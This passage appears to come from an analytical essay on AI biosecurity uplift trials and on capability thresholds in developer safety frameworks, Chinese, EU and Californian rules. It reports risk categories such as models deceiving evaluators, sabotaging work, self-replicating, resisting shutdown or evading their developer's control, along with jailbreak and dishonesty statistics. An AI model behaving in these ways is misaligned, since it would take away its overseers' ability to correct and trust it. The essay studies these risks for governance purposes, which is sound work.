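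An earlier, much smaller laboratory pilot had a similar result. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) compared people using only the internet with people who also had ChatGPT. One more person finished the work in the ChatGPT group, a difference too small to support any conclusion.

The results were quite different for tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with the internet alone, and they beat the experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. Both trials used models from roughly the same months of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The users and scoring also differed, but the difference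 in tasks probably explains most of the gap between 4.16 and 0.79.

Amazon's trial is the only one here that covers all four kinds of weapon. Gupta and colleagues asked 527 participants with some basic scientific training to write attack plans, which experts graded without knowing whether a model had helped. One group planned without the model, one planned with it, and one planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This design measures uplift in creating a plan separately from uplift in improving one. The researchers counted uplift as material only if both kinds were statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale.

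Only the radiological plans met that standard. Chemical plans improved in some respects when people revised them with the model, but biological plans, the usual focus of concern, showed the least uplift. The experts also judged the model's instruction equal to an expert's or better in 69% of the chemical cases they sampled, yet the chemical plans showed no material uplift. A model can evidently give good instruction without adding much to what people could find for themselves.

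Amazon then trained the model against those requests, updated its content filters and repeated the tests. It reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The newest trial dropped the internet-only group. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes 20 novices who had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either Beam or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Kimi users averaged 6.6 and Beam users 0.4, but eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. The developers conclude that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but the trial can't support that because every participant used a model. It can only test whether releasing Beam would add to what Kimi K3 already provides, and 20 people are too few to test that well.

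### Tacit skill and proxy tasks

Biosecurity researchers have long argued that written advice is not enough to make a biological weapon. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to recognise by eye when a culture is unhealthy. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, a chatbot shouldn't make much difference.

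Hong and colleagues found some support for this. After eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, more than 90% of participants in both groups had not completed the central tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to perform a technique by hand. The AI users also became less convinced over time that the models were helping.

But some of the skills were easier to learn than experts had expected. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a task that supposedly requires a mentor. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot with eight people in which both groups did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work. The pilot found no uplift, but Anthropic argues that it still weakens the case for tacit knowledge as a barrier. This is a fair reading,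 although the tasks were simple. It also creates a problem for the concept of uplift, because if beginners can succeed with the internet alone, measured uplift will be small even though the danger is larger.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

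Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offer better evidence in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the large laboratory trial. They examined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for one of the hardest tasks. The task's first step was to choose materials, which participants could do at a computer. The original study had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong materials. Only 29 went on to use a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) finished.

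Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' bad advice partly explains the disappointing result, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% is an upper estimate, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more skilful. Still, if they are right about the newer models, the null result from 2025 will soon be out of date. Repeating the trial with current models would settle more than further argument about tacit knowledge.

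The other main objection concerns proxy tasks. Researchers can't ask people to make a weapon, so they use multiple-choice questions, written plans or work with harmless materials. Epoch AI points out that models have reached near-perfect scores on most public question sets about biological risk, so these tests can no longer distinguish one frontier model from another. One of the researchers behind the large laboratory trial had wanted to know whether such scores translated into real help (reflection published by METR, 2026). OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting in their own specialities, but the novices with access to it still mostly failed.

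Developers accept much of this. Anthropic calls written trials substantially weaker proxies for the real world, which also involves obtaining materials and persisting after failures. Gupta and colleagues regard the gap as irreducible, because nobody is allowed to carry out the plans. The usual reply is that a low score is still reassuring, even if a high score proves little, because someone who can't write a sound plan with a model's help probably can't carry one out either.

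The reply works only if participants get the best out of the model, and they often don't. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone frequently scored higher than novices working with the same models. A low score may therefore show that a particular group used the model badly in 2025, which is weak evidence of how well people would use it after another year of practice.

Some critics think the trials study the wrong people, because experts need less help and so might be the first to come within reach of a weapon using AI. OpenAI's early figures are consistent with this. In 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on planning tasks with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of the plans was fully viable. No laboratory trial with experts has been published yet. Novices remain a reasonable concern because there are so many more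 of them, but finding no uplift for novices doesn't show that there is none for others.

### The wording in eight documents

Most of the documents that adopted the concept don't require a trial, and some don't require a comparison. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 described models that might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons. This wording implies a comparison, but the order doesn't give a baseline or say how large the change must be. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its wording had already spread.

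| Document | Weapons covered | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | CBRN | Substantially lower barriers for non-experts |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | CBRN | Meaningfully better help than existing resources |
| NIST's generative AI profile, July 2024 | CBRN and other dangerous materials or agents | Easier access to harmful information or design capabilities |
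| TC260's Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile | Much lower barriers for non-experts |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological under study | Meaningful help beyond tools available in 2021 |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | CBRN | Significantly lower barriers or greater impact |
| TC260's Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile | Extremists or terrorists gain knowledge and capabilities |
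| California's SB 53, September 2025 | CBRN | Expert-level help with creating or releasing a weapon |

The EU Code stays close to the original idea but widens it in two ways. It covers accidents as well as attacks, and it includes models that make an attack more destructive without making it easier. The second addition covers help given to experts, which a definition based on lowering barriers for beginners would miss.

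SB 53 uses a fixed standard, expert-level help, instead of the difference a model makes. This could matter a lot, since Amazon's model often gave expert-level instruction about all four kinds of weapon but produced material uplift for only one. The law partly restores the comparison by excluding information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form, but developers could still dispute whether personal tutoring is "substantially similar" to a textbook.

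### Where radiological and nuclear weapons fade

OpenAI's first framework had a single category for all four types of weapon. In April 2025 the company kept biological and chemical weapons as a tracked category, with a threshold and required safeguards, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research categories, which carry weaker commitments. It tracks only risks that meet several criteria, including being severe, measurable and new because of AI. The revision also set an explicit baseline of resources available in 2021. The earlier version compared models with existing resources such as textbooks and search engines, which improve every year.

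Other developers have kept the term CBRN but tested for only some of the four risks it covers. Meta's trial covered biological and chemical attacks. Anthropic's threshold refers to CBRN weapons, but its own tests in 2025 concerned biology. It relied on British and American government institutes for chemical risks and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic does not publish the nuclear and radiological results, so the absence of public results may reflect secrecy as much as neglect.

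There are good reasons to put biology first. Anthropic argues that a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have removed some of the material obstacles. A nuclear weapon still requires material that states guard closely, and a chatbot's advice doesn't remove that obstacle.

The argument is weaker for radiological weapons. Dropping them looks premature after Amazon's trial, which found material uplift only in that category, a year after OpenAI had stopped tracking it. Uplift measures how much a model helps, not how many people could die, so this result doesn't make radiological weapons the greatest danger. The attacks in Amazon's scenarios were meant to cause 100 or more casualties, far fewer than a pandemic could cause. One trial of one model is also weak evidence. But a developer that never runs the test won't find out whether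 its own model provides similar uplift.

### Where missiles enter

TC260's 2024 framework warned that AI could greatly reduce the capabilities non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The American order had also referred to non-experts and used the same four verbs in the same sequence. A drafter starting from scratch would probably have written "manufacture" for missiles, not "synthesise". This is strong evidence that the Chinese drafters worked from the American wording, directly or through another text that had copied it.

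But the list of weapons changed. The Chinese phrase *he sheng hua dao* (核生化导) combines the characters for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile. These categories match China's export controls, which around 2002 had separate regulations for goods related to each. The drafters seem to have kept the American sentence but replaced its homeland-security list with the one Chinese officials already used for non-proliferation. This fits Acharya's account of localisation unusually well, because the drafters changed the part that had a local equivalent.

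China's white paper on arms control, published in November 2025, reflects the same tradition. It deals with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons under their existing treaties, opposes the spread of weapons of mass destruction and their means of delivery, and discusses AI separately as an emerging field, mainly in connection with military use. In this tradition, the danger comes chiefly from states and from the goods and technology that cross their borders, whereas most of the trials try to imitate a lone beginner with a chatbot.

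Because of this substitution, a Chinese developer that tests for everything on TC260's list would ask its model about missile guidance but might never ask about radioactive sources. An American developer would do the opposite, and both could report that they had covered weapons of mass destruction.

### From a difference to access

NIST, the US standards agency, defines its category "CBRN Information or Capabilities" as eased access to harmful information or design capabilities. "Eased" still implies a comparison, but a much looser one than "uplift" does, because a person can get information more easily without becoming more likely to succeed. The agency knew about this distinction, since its profile cites studies that found little benefit beyond ordinary search engines and notes that producing a weapon still takes expertise, materials and infrastructure.

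TC260 moved further in 2025, when its second framework dropped the sentence about non-experts and described a loss of control over weapons knowledge and capabilities. The committee reasons that training data usually include some basic theory about these weapons and that models can retrieve more from outside sources. In its view, extremists or terrorists could use both to learn how to design, make and use the weapons, and existing controls would then stop working. The new passage covers capabilities as well as knowledge, so it doesn't limit the danger to access to information. But it no longer says that AI must make anyone more capable than they would be without it.

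If the risk is that a model contains dangerous knowledge, the natural remedy is to remove that knowledge. TC260 had already asked for this in 2024, when it told developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from training. The 2025 wording then brought the definition of the risk into line with this remedy. The remedy may have appealed partly because a regulator can check a dataset far more cheaply than it can run an eight-week trial.

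Excluding data may well help, especially for models with downloadable weights, since users can remove their other safeguards fairly easily. But a model that can search outside sources may find what its developer left out, as TC260's own description suggests. Another weakness is that much of the useful help isn't about weapons. The participants in the large laboratory trial needed to know how to keep cells alive and which materials to order, and a developer can't remove that knowledge from a model without making it useless to biologists.

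A model with no weapons data could therefore satisfy TC260's instruction and still help a beginner through months of ordinary laboratory work. Another model would breach the instruction by repeating a paragraph on nerve agents from an old textbook, even if this made its user no more capable than access to a library would.

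## Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Developers set capability thresholds to decide in advance how they will respond to test results, such as those from an uplift trial. The decision is harder once a model is finished and has a launch date. Anthropic published the first set of thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months.

### Where the idea came from

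Laboratories that handle pathogens work at one of four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff study microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, and they need little more than gloves and a sink. At level 4, they study viruses such as Ebola, often in sealed suits with their own air supply. A laboratory that can't provide the precautions an organism requires shouldn't work with it.

Anthropic acknowledged in its first policy that it had loosely modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on this system. But the system relies on microbiologists usually knowing which organism they are handling, whereas AI developers find out what a model can do by building and then testing it. They therefore needed a rule about how early a test should trigger a warning.

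US regulations set safety limits for nuclear reactors. An operator who exceeds one must shut the reactor down and get the regulator's permission to restart it. Automatic protection must start earlier, at a setting that keeps the reactor from reaching the limit. AI developers' safety margins serve a similar purpose, though their frameworks have no equivalent of the nuclear regulator. The similarity is weak evidence that developers borrowed the idea from nuclear engineering, since most people designing an alarm would make it go off early.

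In May 2023, Toby Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, other AI companies and several research groups proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities, such as acquiring weapons, attacking computer systems and deceiving people. Developers would use the results to decide whether to keep training a model or release it. That September, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made such tests the basis for a conditional promise called a "responsible scaling policy". In it, a developer states which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop training or releasing models until those protections improve.

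*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 essay by one of the people who developed the idea with METR, explains the idea's purpose. A company that has publicly called a model unsafe to train without certain protections has a strong reason to build them quickly. The promise could therefore do some good long before any model reached the threshold, if the company expected to keep it.

### One threshold in six steps

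A typical framework has six steps:

1. Threat model: describe how a model could contribute to severe harm.
2. Threshold: state the ability that would make this harm plausible.
3. Evaluation: test whether the model has that ability.
4. Safety margin: allow for weak tests and for progress before the next one.
5. Required safeguard: list the protections that the threshold calls for.
6. Decision: choose whether to train, use or release the model.

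Anthropic has taken its threshold for automated AI research through all six. The current wording is in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version listed on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

If AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, progress could be so fast that dangerous abilities of every kind emerge before anyone has prepared for them.

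Either of two conditions meets Anthropic's threshold. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is that AI capabilities improve at twice the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help. For the second condition, automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further.

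"Twice the pace" means two years of progress in one. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, the combined gain is 9-fold a year (3 × 3). Two years at that rate bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled if developers gain 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the pace.

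Evaluation is difficult because no single test measures the pace of a whole company's research. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that models have also become too capable for Anthropic's best task-based tests. The company relies on trends instead, and in August it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is surely smaller than the error in any such estimate.

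METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's published evidence that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation, so people in the same organisation can interpret the same threshold differently.

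Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold safety margin in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The company planned to test its models at each fourfold increase in effective compute. If danger began at 600 units, for example, its tests had to give a warning at 100. A model that reached 99 units without triggering the warning would be tested again at 396, still well short of 600.

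Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluation couldn't support such a precise figure. It also admitted that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. The current policy has a looser margin, since Anthropic can declare the research threshold met if it only expects the doubling. This lets the company act earlier, but outsiders would need to see its forecasts to check its judgment.

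The safeguards include ambitious security research, systematic checks of the models' alignment, and logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic's separate recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding. They call for a strong argument that no malicious insider, not even the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally.

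Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had determined it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", as Zinner reports. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the assessment concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the company's expected rate of progress.

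*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The timing suggests that the threshold may have worked as its designers hoped. But meeting the threshold doesn't automatically oblige Anthropic to stop, and a pause on general release doesn't prevent a company from using models internally, which is the source of most of the danger in this threat model.

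### What changed after the first versions

| Developer | First version | Latest version | Main risks added | Risks removed or given less weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 3.4, July 2026 | Automated research; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Autonomous replication; radiological and nuclear weapons |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 2, April 2025 | Misalignment during internal use | Persuasion; radiological and nuclear weapons |
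| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 3.1, April 2026 | Harmful manipulation; misalignment | Autonomy as a separate category |

All three companies now pay more attention to misalignment. Anthropic's threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge, and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The threshold depends partly on what people let a model do, so an existing model could cross it if a company gave the model more access.

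*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, welcomes OpenAI's new attention to misalignment in models used inside the company. But it criticizes OpenAI for not specifying how much assurance the safeguards must provide, which makes the framework a weak commitment.

According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, the company's first framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. When it announced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) added the risk that models might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The EU Code of Practice, published two months earlier, uses the same three verbs in the same order. The match is fairly good evidence that the company worked from the Code or its drafts.

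Autonomous replication was one of Anthropic's original reasons to tighten safeguards, but in 2024 the company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" that only prompted more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had chosen replication while it was still working out the threats, and later decided that the capability levels it had in mind didn't justify stronger protections.

The weapons categories have also diverged. Anthropic's current table covers only chemical and biological weapons, much as OpenAI's tracked category does. Google DeepMind widened its original biosecurity category to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Anthropic also leaves cyberattacks out of its main threat models. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds this omission odd, even if a cyberattack alone might not be catastrophic enough to qualify.

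OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about persuasion within about five months. OpenAI's first framework set its highest persuasion threshold at models whose content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interests. The company removed the category in April 2025 because persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI planned to deal with persuasion by restricting political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service and monitoring use. In September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

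thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but argues that this doesn't excuse the developer. That seems right for a model anywhere near the old threshold. Terms of service bind customers, and a model that could talk almost anyone into anything would be dangerous even if every customer obeyed them.

### Promises to pause

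In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still described its policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It had made that promise regardless of what other developers did. Since February 2026, Anthropic has firmly promised to delay in only two situations:

- It is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model. It will then delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
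- All competitors with such models can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

This doesn't cover a close race in which at least one competitor has doubtful safeguards, which is probably the most common situation. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it hasn't promised to pause.

Its reason is that one company can't control the total risk. If a careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful developers determine the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. But every company in the race can reason this way, and if each will stop only when the others are safe, none has to stop first. The change also weakens the original purpose of the promise, because a company that can continue without safeguards has less reason to develop them quickly.

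Researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, were cautiously sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They argue that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't follow, but they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

OpenAI had made a similar exception in 2025. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, and a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. Previously it would release nothing above "medium". The exception for a rival's release did loosen the policy, but the contrast is misleading for "high risk" models. The old limit applied to a model's risk after safeguards, while the new levels describe what the model can do before them, so a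 highly capable model with excellent safeguards could have passed under the old rules too.

Some 2026 revisions made frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels", which trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. By contrast, in May 2025 Anthropic had excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the security standard for Claude Opus 4, which it released that month. It argued that weapons misuse was more likely to come from many users bypassing the safeguards than from an employee stealing the model.

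Anthropic also revised its research threshold twice after the February rewrite. In April it clarified that the threshold required AI to double the rate of progress rather than researchers' productivity. In July it decided that a constant or slowing rate of progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Each change has a sensible explanation, but a company that rewrites a threshold while approaching it will struggle to convince outsiders that the threshold constrains it.

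### From Seoul to other companies

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the 16 companies that promised to publish frameworks also promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They said they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Companies could define the thresholds through a model's capabilities, and many did, so in practice their commitments about risk became statements about what models can do.

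The format predates the Seoul summit, since Google DeepMind had published its first framework days earlier. The summit turned a practice of three companies into a promise by companies on several continents, including China's Zhipu. Later frameworks kept the general format but changed the threshold.

NAVER, a South Korean technology company, planned to test its models every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. Anthropic's first policy had used both figures, though it used the factor of six for its safety margin. That factor is unusual enough to be good evidence of borrowing, and NAVER seems to have adopted it for a different purpose. A few months later, Anthropic dropped the factor of six and extended the three-month interval to six months.

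Meta's framework of February 2025 starts with specific catastrophic scenarios. Meta promised to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of them, and not to release a model that gave significant uplift towards one. The word "uniquely" makes the stricter rule hard to trigger, because if two models had the same ability, neither would meet the condition.

xAI chose numbers in August 2025. For loss of control, its criterion was that a model should be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. This is easy to verify, but it measures a behaviour rather than a capability. A model could meet the criterion by lying 49% of the time.

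Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* links to Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, METR's collection of frameworks, and technical reports from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Two months before version 3.1 came out, the Forum published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), its first report on applying frameworks to a specific danger.

### Yellow and red lines in Shanghai

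In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with two lines for each risk. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line is an intolerable threshold. Developers can routinely deploy models below the yellow line, with monitoring. For models between the lines, they should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. For models beyond the red line, they should suspend development, deployment or both.

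The yellow line serves roughly the same purpose as Google DeepMind's tracked levels, which came nine months later. The timing doesn't show that Google DeepMind borrowed the idea, since Anthropic and others had used early warnings before either. The Shanghai framework makes no exception for a competitor's behaviour, so the red line as written is stricter than Anthropic's current promise. But the framework's writers test many other companies' models and cannot suspend those companies' work.

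The laboratory assessed seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. It treated self-replication as a separate area even though Anthropic had demoted it. No model crossed a red line in the 2025 tests, but most reached the yellow zone for persuasion, which OpenAI had stopped tracking three months earlier.

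Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, compared models from 15 developers. Each model gets a capability score and a safety score from public benchmarks, and a Risk Index for each area. A capable model has a high index if its safeguards are weak but can have a low one if they are strong, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did. Concordia's summary, *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, reports these results.

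| Area | Rise in the highest Risk Index over a year | One of the underlying results |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 31% | The best score for exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| Biological | 38% | Four models beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols |
| Chemical | 17% | Only 30% of models refused more than 80% of harmful questions |
| Loss of control | 50% | 30% of models scored below 50 out of 100 for honesty |

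The index is useful for comparing models, but a 50% rise doesn't mean a loss of control has become 50% more likely. The honesty scores come from MASK, the same benchmark xAI uses. Concordia reasonably calls honesty an early warning indicator, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities, but the scores don't measure whether people could stop the model.

The 2026 results were less uniform. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. In August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so some of the increase may come from changes in the scoring rather than in the models.

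### Categories that came back from regulation

The EU Code of Practice drew on the companies' frameworks, and its categories have since appeared in documents written for developers. The clearest example is METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025), which copies the Code's four systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR released it into the public domain for companies to reuse, but wrote it from the perspective of a hypothetical developer, so it isn't evidence that any company has adopted the categories.

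METR kept the headings but narrowed what goes under them. The CBRN threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons. METR leaves out radiological weapons because it expects few deaths from them, and nuclear weapons because a model can't supply the material. It lists both sabotage by a model and a threshold for AI research under loss of control. A model can reach the AI research threshold without any loss of control, either by succeeding half the time at machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours or by more than doubling the speed of researchers' work.

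Anthropic's research threshold also uses a factor of two, but applies it to progress in AI capabilities. A model that doubled the speed of researchers' work could meet METR's example threshold and fall well short of Anthropic's.

A November revision of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) adds clauses from California's SB 53 and uses colours to mark which clauses come from which law, which helps researchers trace borrowed text. METR states that the example isn't what it would recommend if regulation didn't require it, and that it doesn't believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels.

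In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices match the EU Code and California's law. The document includes sections on loss of control and harmful manipulation. Persuasion thus returned to an OpenAI safety document, under the regulators' name for it, 13 months after the company had dropped it from its Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework still has no persuasion category, but OpenAI (2026) describes it as the foundation of its approach.

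Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its Responsible Scaling Policy and, for legal compliance, addresses SB 53's definition in a separate document. A company can therefore adopt a regulator's category for reporting without making it a threshold for its own decisions.

### Shared headings and actual practice

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies. The policies are most alike on administration and less alike on the parts that could stop a project. All 12 explain who is accountable and how the company will update the policy. Nine cover how often to run evaluations, eight include conditions for halting development (those of NAVER, Cohere, Amazon and xAI do not), and seven deal with elicitation, which means trying hard enough to bring out a model's full ability.

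The count also groups very different promises under one element. Meta's rule about uniquely enabling a catastrophe and Anthropic's original promise both count as conditions for halting development.

Concordia's 2025 results suggest that safeguards vary at least as much as the frameworks do. On one test of harmful biology questions, 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, while 35% refused less than 20% of the time. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 for resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Some of the weaker models came from developers without a framework, so these figures can't show how often companies break their promises, but they do show that protection can be very uneven in an industry whose frameworks share the same headings.

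The evidence about Anthropic is more direct. Reviewing its first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. The poor elicitation matters much more than the missed deadline, because it can make a model look safer than it is. The August 2026 risk report revealed a more serious lapse, an eleven-month gap in a safeguard's coverage, which the company hadn't noticed earlier. According to the blog commentary on that report, Anthropic raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk for the period because of the gap.

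External reviewers have challenged Anthropic's reasoning too. In February 2026 the company concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's report didn't adequately support this conclusion. METR's reviewers saw much more confidential material for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

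The redactions may be justified, since publishing research secrets could speed up what the threshold is meant to guard against. But they leave the public relying on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. GovAI had similar reservations about Anthropic's new reports and roadmaps, which it considers valuable but still largely dependent on self-reporting.

Most of these lapses are public because Anthropic disclosed them or let METR look. A company that published a similar framework and nothing else would have fewer known lapses, so the available evidence can't show which developer follows its thresholds most closely.

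## Thresholds in laws, codes and national standards

Developers' thresholds describe what a model can do, while most thresholds in public rules measure something else, such as training computation, casualties or the number of users. A model can therefore cross one threshold and stay far below another, even if everyone agrees about what it can do.

### Compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 250 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Developers can make this estimate before training begins, without any agreement on how to test for dangerous abilities.

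The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. As Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), the developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The developer has to notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach.

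California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Their developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, among other duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of companies under the law at about five to eight.

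California's figure almost certainly came from the US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to notify the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 repeats the order's definition nearly word for word, including the phrase "integer or floating-point operations". The order was no longer in force when California enacted SB 53.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, regulates very large models separately from high-impact AI. A decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's safety and rights. Developers of such models must manage risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry.

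Koessler and colleagues call compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and recommend it only as a first filter, which is roughly how these laws use it. The EU rule still refers to capability, treating a large amount of compute as evidence of "high-impact capabilities". California's definition doesn't mention any level of capability.

### Casualties and damage

SB 53 also has a threshold of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

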